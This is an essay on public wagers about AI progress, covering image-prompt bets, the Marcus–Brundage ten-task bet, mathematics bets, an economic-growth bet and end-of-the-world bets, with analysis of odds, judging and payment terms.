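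Alexander's marking was not very consistent. He rejected DALL-E 2's picture of a farmer because the farmer was in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, joking that he was being unkind. He accepted Imagen's picture of a robot that was hard to recognise as a farmer, because it had a little hat and the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. Both decisions are defensible, but he was stricter with the older model, and accepting Imagen's picture gave him his third success.

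His readers protested, and Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, offered to have his staff check. They first tried to guess the prompts from the pictures. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a cathedral or a bell on a tail, but this is weak evidence that the pictures lacked them, since people leave things out when they describe a picture. Surge then showed ten raters each picture with its prompt and asked whether it was accurate. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, while the tenth thought it looked like neither an oil painting nor a factory. Five accepted the best picture of the llama. The basketball pictures failed outright, so Surge credited Imagen with one prompt out of five.

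The llama had a round object on its rump that some raters took for a globe. Others weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot, and some thought the rider looked like a teenager instead of a child. Another picture clearly showed a bell, but on the llama's body instead of its tail. The bell's position mattered because a model that puts the bell somewhere else hasn't followed the prompt, though a casual viewer would probably have accepted any of these flaws.

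The basketball is a similar test, because basketballs are usually orange and a model that draws the usual kind has ignored the word "red". Most raters saw orange. The picture would have failed even if they had seen red, because none of them could see a farmer or a cathedral.

Surge also had 20 raters compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, including the farmer. They noticed that the cat prompt was ambiguous, since it could mean that the man was wearing the hat. The comparison suggests that the two models were closer than Alexander's scores of three and zero. He accepted the verdict and agreed to wait until 2025.

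| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| Soon afterwards | Imagen, same pictures | Surge | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

### Forecasting a judge

Surge returned to the prompts in January 2024 to settle a forecasting question about whether any model had met the bet's standard by the end of 2023. DALL-E 3 succeeded on the cat and farmer prompts. It came closest to a third success on the fox prompt, where the fox wore lipstick in one picture but the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox.

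Most forecasters had expected a win. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, from 85 people, and an outcome of No. Alexander puts prediction markets at 62%. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.38, respectively, but may come from different dates.

A 90% forecast should fail one time in ten, and DALL-E 3 was only one picture short, so this result alone doesn't prove that forecasters were overconfident. But they may have predicted whether they themselves would find the pictures good enough, when the Metaculus question was whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Chen's staff had already shown how strict they were. Some traders were furious when Chen didn't find the pictures good enough, and one insulted him.

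By December 2024, Alexander thought that Imagen 3 had met the standard. He couldn't reach Chen to check, so this time he waited. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which was more lenient than Surge's raters had been in 2022. This leniency didn't affect the result, because the other four pictures were enough to win.

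### The judge and the date

Alexander and Caplan each judged a bet in which they had a stake, but only Alexander ruled in his own favour. He published his verdict with the pictures, so readers could challenge it at once. Caplan also publishes the answers and his marks, which is probably a better safeguard than the appeal to Tabarrok. Outsiders can see, for example, that he took three points off for a mistake, though nobody can make him change the mark.

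Gwern had more power than Tabarrok, since he could decide the whole bet. But the terms brought him in only if Alexander and Vitor disagreed, and they didn't mention Surge, which did most of the judging. Using Surge worked because Alexander chose to accept the company's verdict. If he had insisted on his own count of three out of five, Vitor would have needed Gwern to decide whether the blurry picture of a llama counted.

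The fixed date avoided this problem. The agreement was to test the best model of June 2025, so a success in 2022 would not strictly have counted. A model that succeeds by luck in ten attempts might also fail the next time. By June 2025, the pictures were so much better that the judge's strictness hardly mattered. Alexander decided in hindsight that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence. The delay also shows that he was too optimistic in expecting the models' failures to disappear within months, since by Surge's standard they were still there a year and a half later.

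Caplan and Barnett need to arrange six exams before the end of January 2029, but they have no date for them. Barnett should want to wait for the strongest model, and Caplan has no reason to hurry, so it would help if they agreed beforehand on who starts the process.

### Did the winner show what he claimed?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he accuses Alexander of proving a modest claim and then celebrating a much larger one. The criticism has some merit, because Alexander had explicitly declined in 2022 to say that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality, but in 2025 he described the bet as being about whether AI would "master" it.

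Marcus had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. The five prompts were public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them or on many pictures like them. He wrote new prompts and quickly found failures. One was for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. In one attempt the person had both arms and the bear had only two heads.

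These failures show that GPT-4o had not mastered compositionality, but they are weaker evidence that it had memorised the five scenes. Marcus's prompt was much harder than any of them, because nearly every character had the wrong number of something. A fair test for memorisation would use new prompts about as hard as the old ones. Marcus mentions one that comes close, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. A few dozen more like that, with judges who didn't know which prompts were new, would have shown whether GPT-4o had memorised the original scenes.

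Alexander argues that "real understanding" is just the matching of deeper patterns. People keep naming things that AI will never do without understanding, he says, and AI keeps doing them by matching patterns better. The bet supports him against Vitor, who had expected image models to keep failing at the five scenes. It can't settle the larger question, because the terms allowed any image model, whether it was a bigger version of an existing one or had the kind of new design that the sceptics thought necessary. Marcus said in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that his main claim in 2022 was a different one, that training on more data would not by itself stop models from making things up and reasoning badly.

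Alexander also published a test of his own that GPT-4o failed. He asked for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, reading a newspaper with a particular headline. Most of these details come from the five prompts, and the model had just drawn them correctly in separate pictures, but it could not get them all right in one.

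Alexander compares this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't remember all of it. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time will get all five details right in 77% of five-detail pictures, and all ten right in only 60% of ten-detail pictures, so some decline is to be expected. But a person who is drawing can go back and check the instruction, and the model had access to the prompt throughout. Alexander thinks models will draw detailed pictures correctly once they can draw part of a picture, reread the prompt and continue, though he admits he can't prove it.

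Marcus invited him to bet on that. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and he had needed less than an hour to find half a dozen that a teenager could spot. The prediction needs a test for "easy" before it can become a bet, and the test could be based on his own search. A neutral person would have an hour with the best model available, and Marcus would win if they found six clear failures. The parties would also have to limit how complicated the prompts could be, or he could always win by asking for a crowd of a thousand people, each with a different number of fingers.

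## Bets on expert-level and general ability

When Marcus made that prediction about pictures, he already had a bet on how good AI would be at the end of 2027. He had made it on December 30, 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men promised to donate these amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses where the $22,000 goes.

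### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

| What the task is meant to require | Task |
|---|---|
| An ordinary adult | 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters |
| | 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| | 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious made-up facts |
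| | 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| A human expert | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases |
| | 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description or a conversation with a non-expert |
| The most proficient humans | 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction |
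| | 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays |
| | 9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" |
| | 10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify |

The AI must do tasks 7, 8 and 9 with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This omission probably helped Brundage, since the robot and driving milestones were the clearest failures in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet.

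A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone they like and can take months. They should ask whether AI could do a task at modest cost, which the terms put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Some tailoring is allowed, because people also prepare before they write a screenplay. However, ten completely separate systems would not count, nor would a system built from scratch for a single task.

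The cost allowance avoids a problem that Barnett and Besiroglu had with APPS, where labs stopped reporting scores before the deadline. But the judges may have to guess how a test would have turned out, because nobody is likely to spend $1 million running it to settle a $22,000 bet.

Marcus and Brundage changed the mathematics task after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about it. Litt and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed the task, worked out a narrower version. The AI gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must convert the proofs in all 20. The proofs may quote only theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. Without this limit, converting one short proof could require converting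 decades of earlier work first.

Requiring 20 out of 20 is a strict standard, although the terms describe the change as a softening. An AI that succeeds on 95% of such papers has a 36% chance of passing. Some published proofs also contain mistakes. If 2% of papers have an error that can't be repaired, even a perfect system would fail a third of the time, unless the judges replaced the faulty papers.

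### The offers to Elon Musk

Marcus took most of the tasks from two lists he wrote to challenge Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake and that other supporters soon brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's.

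That offer had five tests, and Musk would have won if AI passed at least three. Four of them, about films, novels, code and proofs, were later used in the bet with Brundage. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. None of the five involved a famous prize. Musk didn't reply to the offer.

In 2024 Elon Musk made a much bolder prediction. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, by Marcus, quotes him as guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised the offer to $10 million. Days later Marcus explained that they could win by showing one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. He listed fourteen things he doubted AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, including babysitting and making Nobel-caliber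 discoveries.

The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply. Traders in a prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers gave a 93% chance that Musk would not accept. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's prediction as missed.

Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed. The money was trivial for him, as Wadhwa and Marcus acknowledged in 2022, and Marcus wrote in 2024 that he wouldn't have taken the second bet in Musk's place. A single counterexample would have decided that bet against Musk, so he could have been right about nearly everything and still lost. The 2022 offer was far more generous, and he might well have done better to accept it.

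### What eight out of ten requires

Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even at 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. If the tasks are independent and each has the same chance $p$, his chance of winning is

$$p^{10}+10p^9(1-p)+45p^8(1-p)^2.$$

This reaches 91% when $p$ is about 89%, so Brundage has to be very confident about every task, including the Nobel-caliber discoveries. Marcus breaks even at only 9%, but a note added to the terms warns against treating this as his estimate, because Brundage's confidence set the odds.

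Correlation between the tasks would help Brundage unless he is very confident about each one. If each task has a 70% chance of success, he has a 38% chance of winning when the tasks are independent and a 70% chance when they all succeed or fail together. Correlation has the opposite effect in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, where the side betting on faster progress needed only two of seven milestones.

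The equal-chance calculation still makes Brundage's position look better than it is, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. He loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must do at least one of the three prize-level tasks (the books, the screenplays and the discoveries). If it does only one of them, it must also do all seven of the others. If each of those seven has a 95% chance, he needs about a 73% chance on each prize-level task to break even. If the seven are certain, he still needs about 55%.

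Scott Alexander thought that Brundage had agreed to terms too favorable to Marcus. Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage* reproduces a comment in which Alexander contrasts Marcus's public claims that AI is mostly hype with the very high bar he got for the bet. Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall just short of writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. For that to happen, AI would also have to fail at least two of the other eight tasks. Still, the complaint is fair, because an AI that made such a discovery would far exceed what most people understood Marcus to be predicting.

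Forecasters agreed that Brundage had a bad deal. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. At those odds, he could expect to lose about $16,000. The same page showed a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, the threshold he had offered Musk in 2022. People could therefore expect rapid progress and still prefer Marcus's side of the bet with Brundage. The 17% forecast is now almost two years old, and AI has done a great deal of mathematics since.

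### The tasks in late 2026

The strongest evidence is on converting proofs. OpenAI published its model Astra's results on ten sets of open problems before releasing the model. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Astra also rewrote each argument in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. By August, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* put the chance that AI could do this for arbitrary proofs before 2030 at 95.8%, up from 90% in January 2025. The question's deadline is two years after the bet's, but I worry more about the demand for a perfect score than about the extra time.

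Much of the evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of game-like puzzles with unstated rules. When it came out in March, the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed. The second figure may be the relevant one, since the bet allows some tailoring. But these are small puzzle games, and "almost any new video game" includes games that require fast reactions in a three-dimensional world.

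The film and novel tasks look achievable. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters already saw a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. Using new releases makes it less likely that the AI has trained on material about the work, provided it can't read the reviews. The film task is harder to mark because the judges must decide what counts as a program knowing when to laugh.

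For obituaries and legal briefs, the main danger is that the AI will make things up. Courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, but those lawyers had not checked the output, and the bet's budget would easily pay for a system that looks up every case. The terms don't specify how many briefs the judges should read, which could matter a lot. If each citation is genuine 99.9% of the time, a brief with 30 citations has no fake ones 97% of the time, but a batch of 50 such briefs has none only 22% of the time.

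The programming task has a similar problem, because nearly all large programs contain bugs, even those by experts. Lean can check every step of a proof, but no similar check can show that a program does what a non-expert had in mind. AI has a reasonable chance if the judges accept the standard of good commercial software, but most human programmers would also fail if the judges took "bug-free" literally.

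Books and screenplays are the hardest to judge without a direct test. One test would be to give critics whole works by AI and by recent prize finalists without telling them which are which. Until AI does well on a test like this, a cautious judge would count both tasks as unmet.

The remaining area, scientific discovery, has changed the most. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that solutions took an average of three hours of computing. One result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. This result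 was one of the few that took more than one prompt.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

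A judge would have a strong case for giving Brundage the discovery task, but there are three plausible objections. The task asks for *scientific* discoveries, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, so the human involvement was not obviously "little". It's also unclear whether either result has shifted a paradigm. OpenAI's October results largely avoid the objection about human involvement, but not the other two.

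If the judges accept the discoveries and reject the books and screenplays, Brundage needs all seven remaining tasks. With a 95% chance on each, he would win the bet 70% of the time, but he needs 91% to break even. He has a much better chance than the forecasters gave him in January 2025, but he probably still wouldn't want to make the same bet today.

Neither man appears to have commented publicly on the bet this year, but Marcus has continued to make the underlying argument. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a February paper by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that strong performance on individual tasks is not enough to show general intelligence. This is in slight tension with the bet, in which Marcus agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. He might reconcile the two by noting that the judges can also consider how general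 the winning systems are.

In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus says that pure language models won't reach AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs, and that companies have quietly begun to do this. The bet allows any kind of AI system, so Marcus could lose it even if he is right that language models need symbolic methods.

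### Litt's bet on mathematics papers

Litt, who had helped to change the mathematics task, made his own bet in March 2025 against Tamay Besiroglu, who had bet on slower progress in 2022 but now bet on faster progress. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, with Litt as the judge. Besiroglu wins if the best AI models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics, published in 2025. The AI must do original research without detailed mathematical guidance, on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper.

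Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, so Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even and Besiroglu needed 25%. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted Litt as writing, "I now expect to lose this bet." He had been moving his predicted dates earlier for a year, but he also thought he had misjudged what existing models could do. He said this misjudgment had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content.

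One of the results that impressed him came from First Proof, a test in which mathematicians took ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own unreleased papers and challenged AI companies to prove them within a week. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of the OpenAI model's proofs and six of the Google DeepMind system's seemed correct, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said this was better than he had expected. In April, Manifold's traders gave Besiroglu a 63% chance of winning.

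Litt's summary of the bet differs slightly from Besiroglu's. Litt describes the standard as "the best few papers published in 2025", and the cost as comparable to that of human experts. That standard is harder to meet than the level of a journal's typical paper. Litt also says the ability must be repeatable, because the bet is a proxy for whether AI is better than top mathematicians at research. He made an exception for a result on the scale of an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he thought would be enough by itself.

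He wrote that eighteen months before Alpöge's announcement. The proof doesn't clearly trigger the exception, because Alpöge worked with Claude throughout and by his own account steered it to the right approach, even if Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Litt did lose a different bet because of the proof. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Matt Schwartz won $200 by betting in December 2024 that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and that Litt lost at even odds. That bet didn't depend on who did the work or how well they wrote it up.

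The cost limit is unlikely to decide the *Annals* bet in Litt's favor. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions to Astra's ten sets of problems would cost about $2,000 in total at the prices it charged for an earlier model, a small fraction of the budget for one paper. Guidance is a more serious issue, because Astra worked on problems that people had already identified as important, and people helped to prepare the manuscripts. If naming a good problem counts as detailed guidance, the AI must find its own problem to meet the terms of the bet.

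Litt still considered this a weakness in September. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) discusses models that can combine known techniques and search enormous numbers of possibilities, but struggle to build theories or identify the right questions. He could hold this view and still expect to lose the bet, since the models have until 2030 to improve. He was also worried about more than the bet, and an August article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as seeing a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost".

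### *Annals* quality and Nobel caliber

Litt's task as a judge is difficult but reasonably well defined. He works on number theory and can compare an AI's paper with those the *Annals* published in 2025. Standards may rise by 2030 as AI makes good results easier to produce, but the terms require Litt to use the 2025 standard. Marcus and Brundage didn't fix a year for "Nobel-caliber", so their judges will have to decide whether to allow for any such rise.

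A paper's quality is also easier to assess soon after it appears than its effect on a field. Whether work is "paradigm-shifting" depends on what other scientists do afterwards, which can take decades to become clear. A panel that met a few years after Wegener proposed continental drift would probably have decided that his theory didn't qualify. Marcus and Brundage's judges may take months, but they can't wait decades to see whether other scientists change their minds.

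An AI could settle the most famous question in number theory without producing an *Annals*-quality paper, because a paper must be readable as well as correct. Alpöge released no readable version of his proof because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and no journal could publish that draft as it stands. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he concedes that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

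Experts disagreed about the proof's value. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes James Maynard, a Fields medallist, as saying that the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once mathematicians understood it. It also quotes Andrew Granville, a number theorist, who called what Alpöge had released "garbled". Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, appreciated the progress but said in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. All three could agree that the theorem was true and still vote differently on whether it was a paradigm-shifting discovery.

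A problem's fame is also an unreliable guide. In July Alpöge used another Anthropic model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for almost 90 years. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, called it a significant achievement for AI but said it hadn't changed his mind about what AI could do. He explained that machines are good at searching through large numbers of formulas, and that the counterexample itself taught mathematicians very little. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports a more general version of this complaint from 25 mathematicians, who argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. A judge who agrees with them will demand more of an AI than one who mainly cares whether the problem was hard.

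One alternative is to ask for the judge's opinion. In Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025), Litt promises to answer yes if he thinks publicly available AI tools outperform most professional mathematicians on July 17, 2028. This avoids arguments about journals and budgets, but traders have to predict what Litt will think. He has promised not to trade in that market, whereas he has a stake in his own verdict in the bet with Besiroglu.

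Litt has dealt with that conflict of interest by saying he will lean towards Besiroglu if the result is unclear, for example if AI can write excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. Marcus and Brundage have not published a rule for doubtful cases. If AI manages the seven tasks without a famous prize attached, $22,000 could depend on whether a few judges count a proof nobody yet understands as a discovery.

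## Odds, stakes and payment

If Litt and Besiroglu were betting to make money, the odds on their *Annals* bet show only that Litt put AI's chance of success below 25% and Besiroglu put it higher. Litt would have had reason to make the bet whether he thought the chance was 24% or 2%.

### What accepted odds reveal

The odds in the August 2026 bet on US economic growth don't show how much the two sides disagree. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20%. MacAskill and Moll could have accepted these odds if they put the probability at 22% and 18%, a small disagreement, or at 90% and 1%.

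Refused offers can narrow the range of probabilities a bettor might hold. Someone who accepts a bet on fast growth at 4 to 1 but turns it down at 2 to 1 probably puts the chance between 20% and 33%. Public records of bets seldom include refused offers, so readers can usually infer only one end of the range.

The size of a stake could also help. Under a rule called the Kelly criterion, a bettor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets should stake this fraction of it:

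$$f = p-\frac{1-p}{b},$$

where $p$ is her probability of winning and $b$ is what she wins per dollar staked. At 4 to 1, a belief of 25% calls for about 6% of her wealth, and a belief of 60% calls for half of it. A stake of $10,000 would therefore suggest a belief of 25% if she had $160,000, and 60% if she had only $20,000. In practice, outsiders rarely know how much money a bettor has, and most people who bet on AI stake too little for the rule to say anything.

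A good negotiator reveals even less, because she asks for odds close to what the other side believes. In an online discussion of a bet on an AI market crash, one participant asked why anyone would accept 5 to 1 when others would offer 7 to 1. Another thought a general market crash within a year was by itself more likely than 1 in 7. Someone who gave an AI crash only a 1 in 7 chance would, in effect, be predicting that AI shares would outperform the rest of the market, and could probably make more by buying a technology fund. Any bet on an AI crash by the end of 2026 has the same problem unless its terms separate a fall in AI shares from a fall in the whole market.

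People also bet to gain publicity, build their reputation or send money to charity, and may accept poor odds to do so. A note on Marcus's bet with Brundage warns readers not to infer his beliefs from his odds. These motives probably matter less in the growth bet, where Ho alone is risking $200,000. Tabarrok, who coined the slogan about bets and bullshit, writes in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side is bullshitting, and that he would side with Moll.

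The 20% figure also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whoever wins. If US output per person jumps by 15% in a year, they may well be richer and have less use for the winnings. Suppose a dollar in that world is worth a fraction $v$ of a dollar in the ordinary one. A faster side that stakes $a$ against $b$ then breaks even at

$$p=\frac{a}{a+vb}.$$

With $v = 0.5$, the break-even chance in the growth bet rises from 20% to 33%. If MacAskill and Moll both believed that fast growth had a 25% chance, MacAskill would have a financial reason to decline the bet and Moll would have one to accept it.

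### The growth bet, clause by clause

Moll proposed the bet on August 14, and both sides had agreed on the terms by August 16. To avoid losing on a technicality, Moll posted the rule about recessions, and MacAskill posted the rule that only humans count as population. Without MacAskill's rule, official statistics that counted millions of AI systems as people could lower GDP per capita just as output was growing rapidly.

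| Clause | The dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| The Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly series for real GDP per capita decides the result | Which measure of output and which correction for inflation to use |
| Growth counts from the highest quarter recorded at least a year earlier | Whether a rebound from a recession is explosive growth |
| Only human beings count as population | Whether AI systems can dilute the figure |
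| The third official estimate decides results between 14.5% and 15.5% | Whether a borderline first estimate is good enough |
| Revisions after settlement don't count | Whether a winner has to give the money back years later |
| Stakes rise with consumer prices from August 2026 | Whether the loser can pay in dollars that buy much less |

The contract is formally three separate bets. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho, so if Ho couldn't pay, Albanie and Cohen would have no claim on Moll. Four of the five would take their winnings in cash, but if MacAskill wins, Moll's $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety and governance or on reducing existential risk.

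The faster side wins as soon as one official release shows enough growth, which could happen years before the deadline. The slower side has to wait for the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. The arbitration clause is the most likely to cause trouble, since the parties may have to choose their arbiter during a dispute, when they can guess which side each candidate would favour.

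### Waiting for the money

Escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes, would protect the winners of the growth bet from a loser who can't or won't pay, but it could be expensive over seven and a half years. Suppose the bettors could earn 5% a year above inflation elsewhere, and the escrow account only kept up with inflation. Moll and Ho would then give up about $106,000 in returns on their $240,000 to win $60,000, so they would be better off not betting even if they were certain to win.

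Without escrow, all five bettors can keep their money invested. The wait shrinks both stakes in today's terms by about the same proportion, so the break-even chance stays close to 20%. But each bettor has to trust the person on the other side for most of a decade.

When Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet on seven milestones in 2022, a reader objected to the cost of waiting for the payout. On the part that ran to 2030, anyone expecting fast progress had to risk $3 to win $1. Even a certain win meant a return of 33% over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year, and the reader expected an index fund to do better. This objection holds only if the bettor sets the money aside until the bet ends, though a careful person might want to.

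One way around this is to define the stakes as the value of an investment. Barnett did so in a bet with Ted Sanders that runs until January 1, 2043. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* reproduces the terms. Barnett wins if gross world product or world primary energy consumption in any year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Sanders would then pay the value at that time of $4,000 invested on July 1, 2023 in VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Otherwise, Barnett pays the value of $1,000 invested in the same fund on the same date. Caplan has agreed to a similar bet with Barnett.

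Either man can buy the shares, hold them for twenty years and know that he can pay. This is especially useful to Sanders, because explosive growth could raise share prices and make his debt much larger. The terms refer to the closing price on July 1, 2023, a Saturday, when the market was closed. Friday's price would presumably do, and the difference is too small to matter.

Investing the stakes makes a long wait cheaper but doesn't shorten it. Tamay Besiroglu proposed a procedure for people who disagree about a distant event but want to settle within a few years. They bet on the event at agreed odds. After a fixed period, each sends a new probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at the same time. Either bettor can then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two new probabilities has moved from the probability implied by the original odds.

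Suppose Ana and Ben bet on whether something will happen by 2045. They agree on a contract that pays $1,000 if it does, at a price of 30%, and Ana takes the yes side. Two years later, she reports a probability of 60% and he reports 40%. The average is 50%, which is 20 points above the original price, so Ben owes her $200.

Ana can gain by exaggerating. If she reports 100%, the average becomes 70% and she collects $400. To prevent this, Besiroglu proposed requiring both bettors to accept further bets based on the probabilities they report. If Ben can make Ana buy a second $1,000 contract at 100%, she pays $1,000 for something she thinks is worth $600. She expects to lose $400 to gain $200, so she does better to tell the truth. Exaggerating by $x$ points moves the average by only $x/2$, so the second bet deters her as long as it is more than half the size of the first. Besiroglu asked only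 that it be a substantial fraction of the first bet.

The procedure rewards a change of opinion, so Ana collects if Ben comes to agree with her, even if the event never happens. That is a reasonable trade-off for quick settlement when both bettors follow the evidence, but two people who share a mistake could settle the bet based on it. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to use a series of two-year contracts of this kind for their 2022 bet. Both had conceded before the first contract would have ended.

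### Betting on the end of the world

Delayed payment is a much bigger problem for someone who bets that AI will kill everyone, because she can't collect if she is right. Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay at the start and the pessimist to pay back a larger sum if the world is still there at the deadline.

Caplan (2017) announced a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by January 1, 2030. The terms are careful about what counts as the end:

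- If any biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, the world has not ended.
- If someone in control of an AI uses it to end the world on purpose, Caplan wins, though he would be in no position to collect.
- If everything looks normal, neither side can argue that we live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everyone.
- If Caplan dies in the meantime, his heirs get the money. Yudkowsky's main heir takes over the debt if he or she inherits more than $200 from him.

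In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted the same terms with larger sums. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500 in January 2030, again adjusted for inflation. Caplan considers this a much better deal than the first because he doubles his money in less than four years instead of thirteen.

Whether he gains depends on what else he could do with the money. If he pays $L$ now, will receive $R$ after $t$ years, and could have earned a real return of $r$ a year elsewhere, he comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

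$$1-\frac{L(1+r)^t}{R}.$$

At a 5% return over four years, $250 would have grown to about $304. Caplan therefore gains unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 39%. That assumes Colbourn is certain to pay if the world survives. If there is a 10% chance that he won't, the threshold falls to about 32%.

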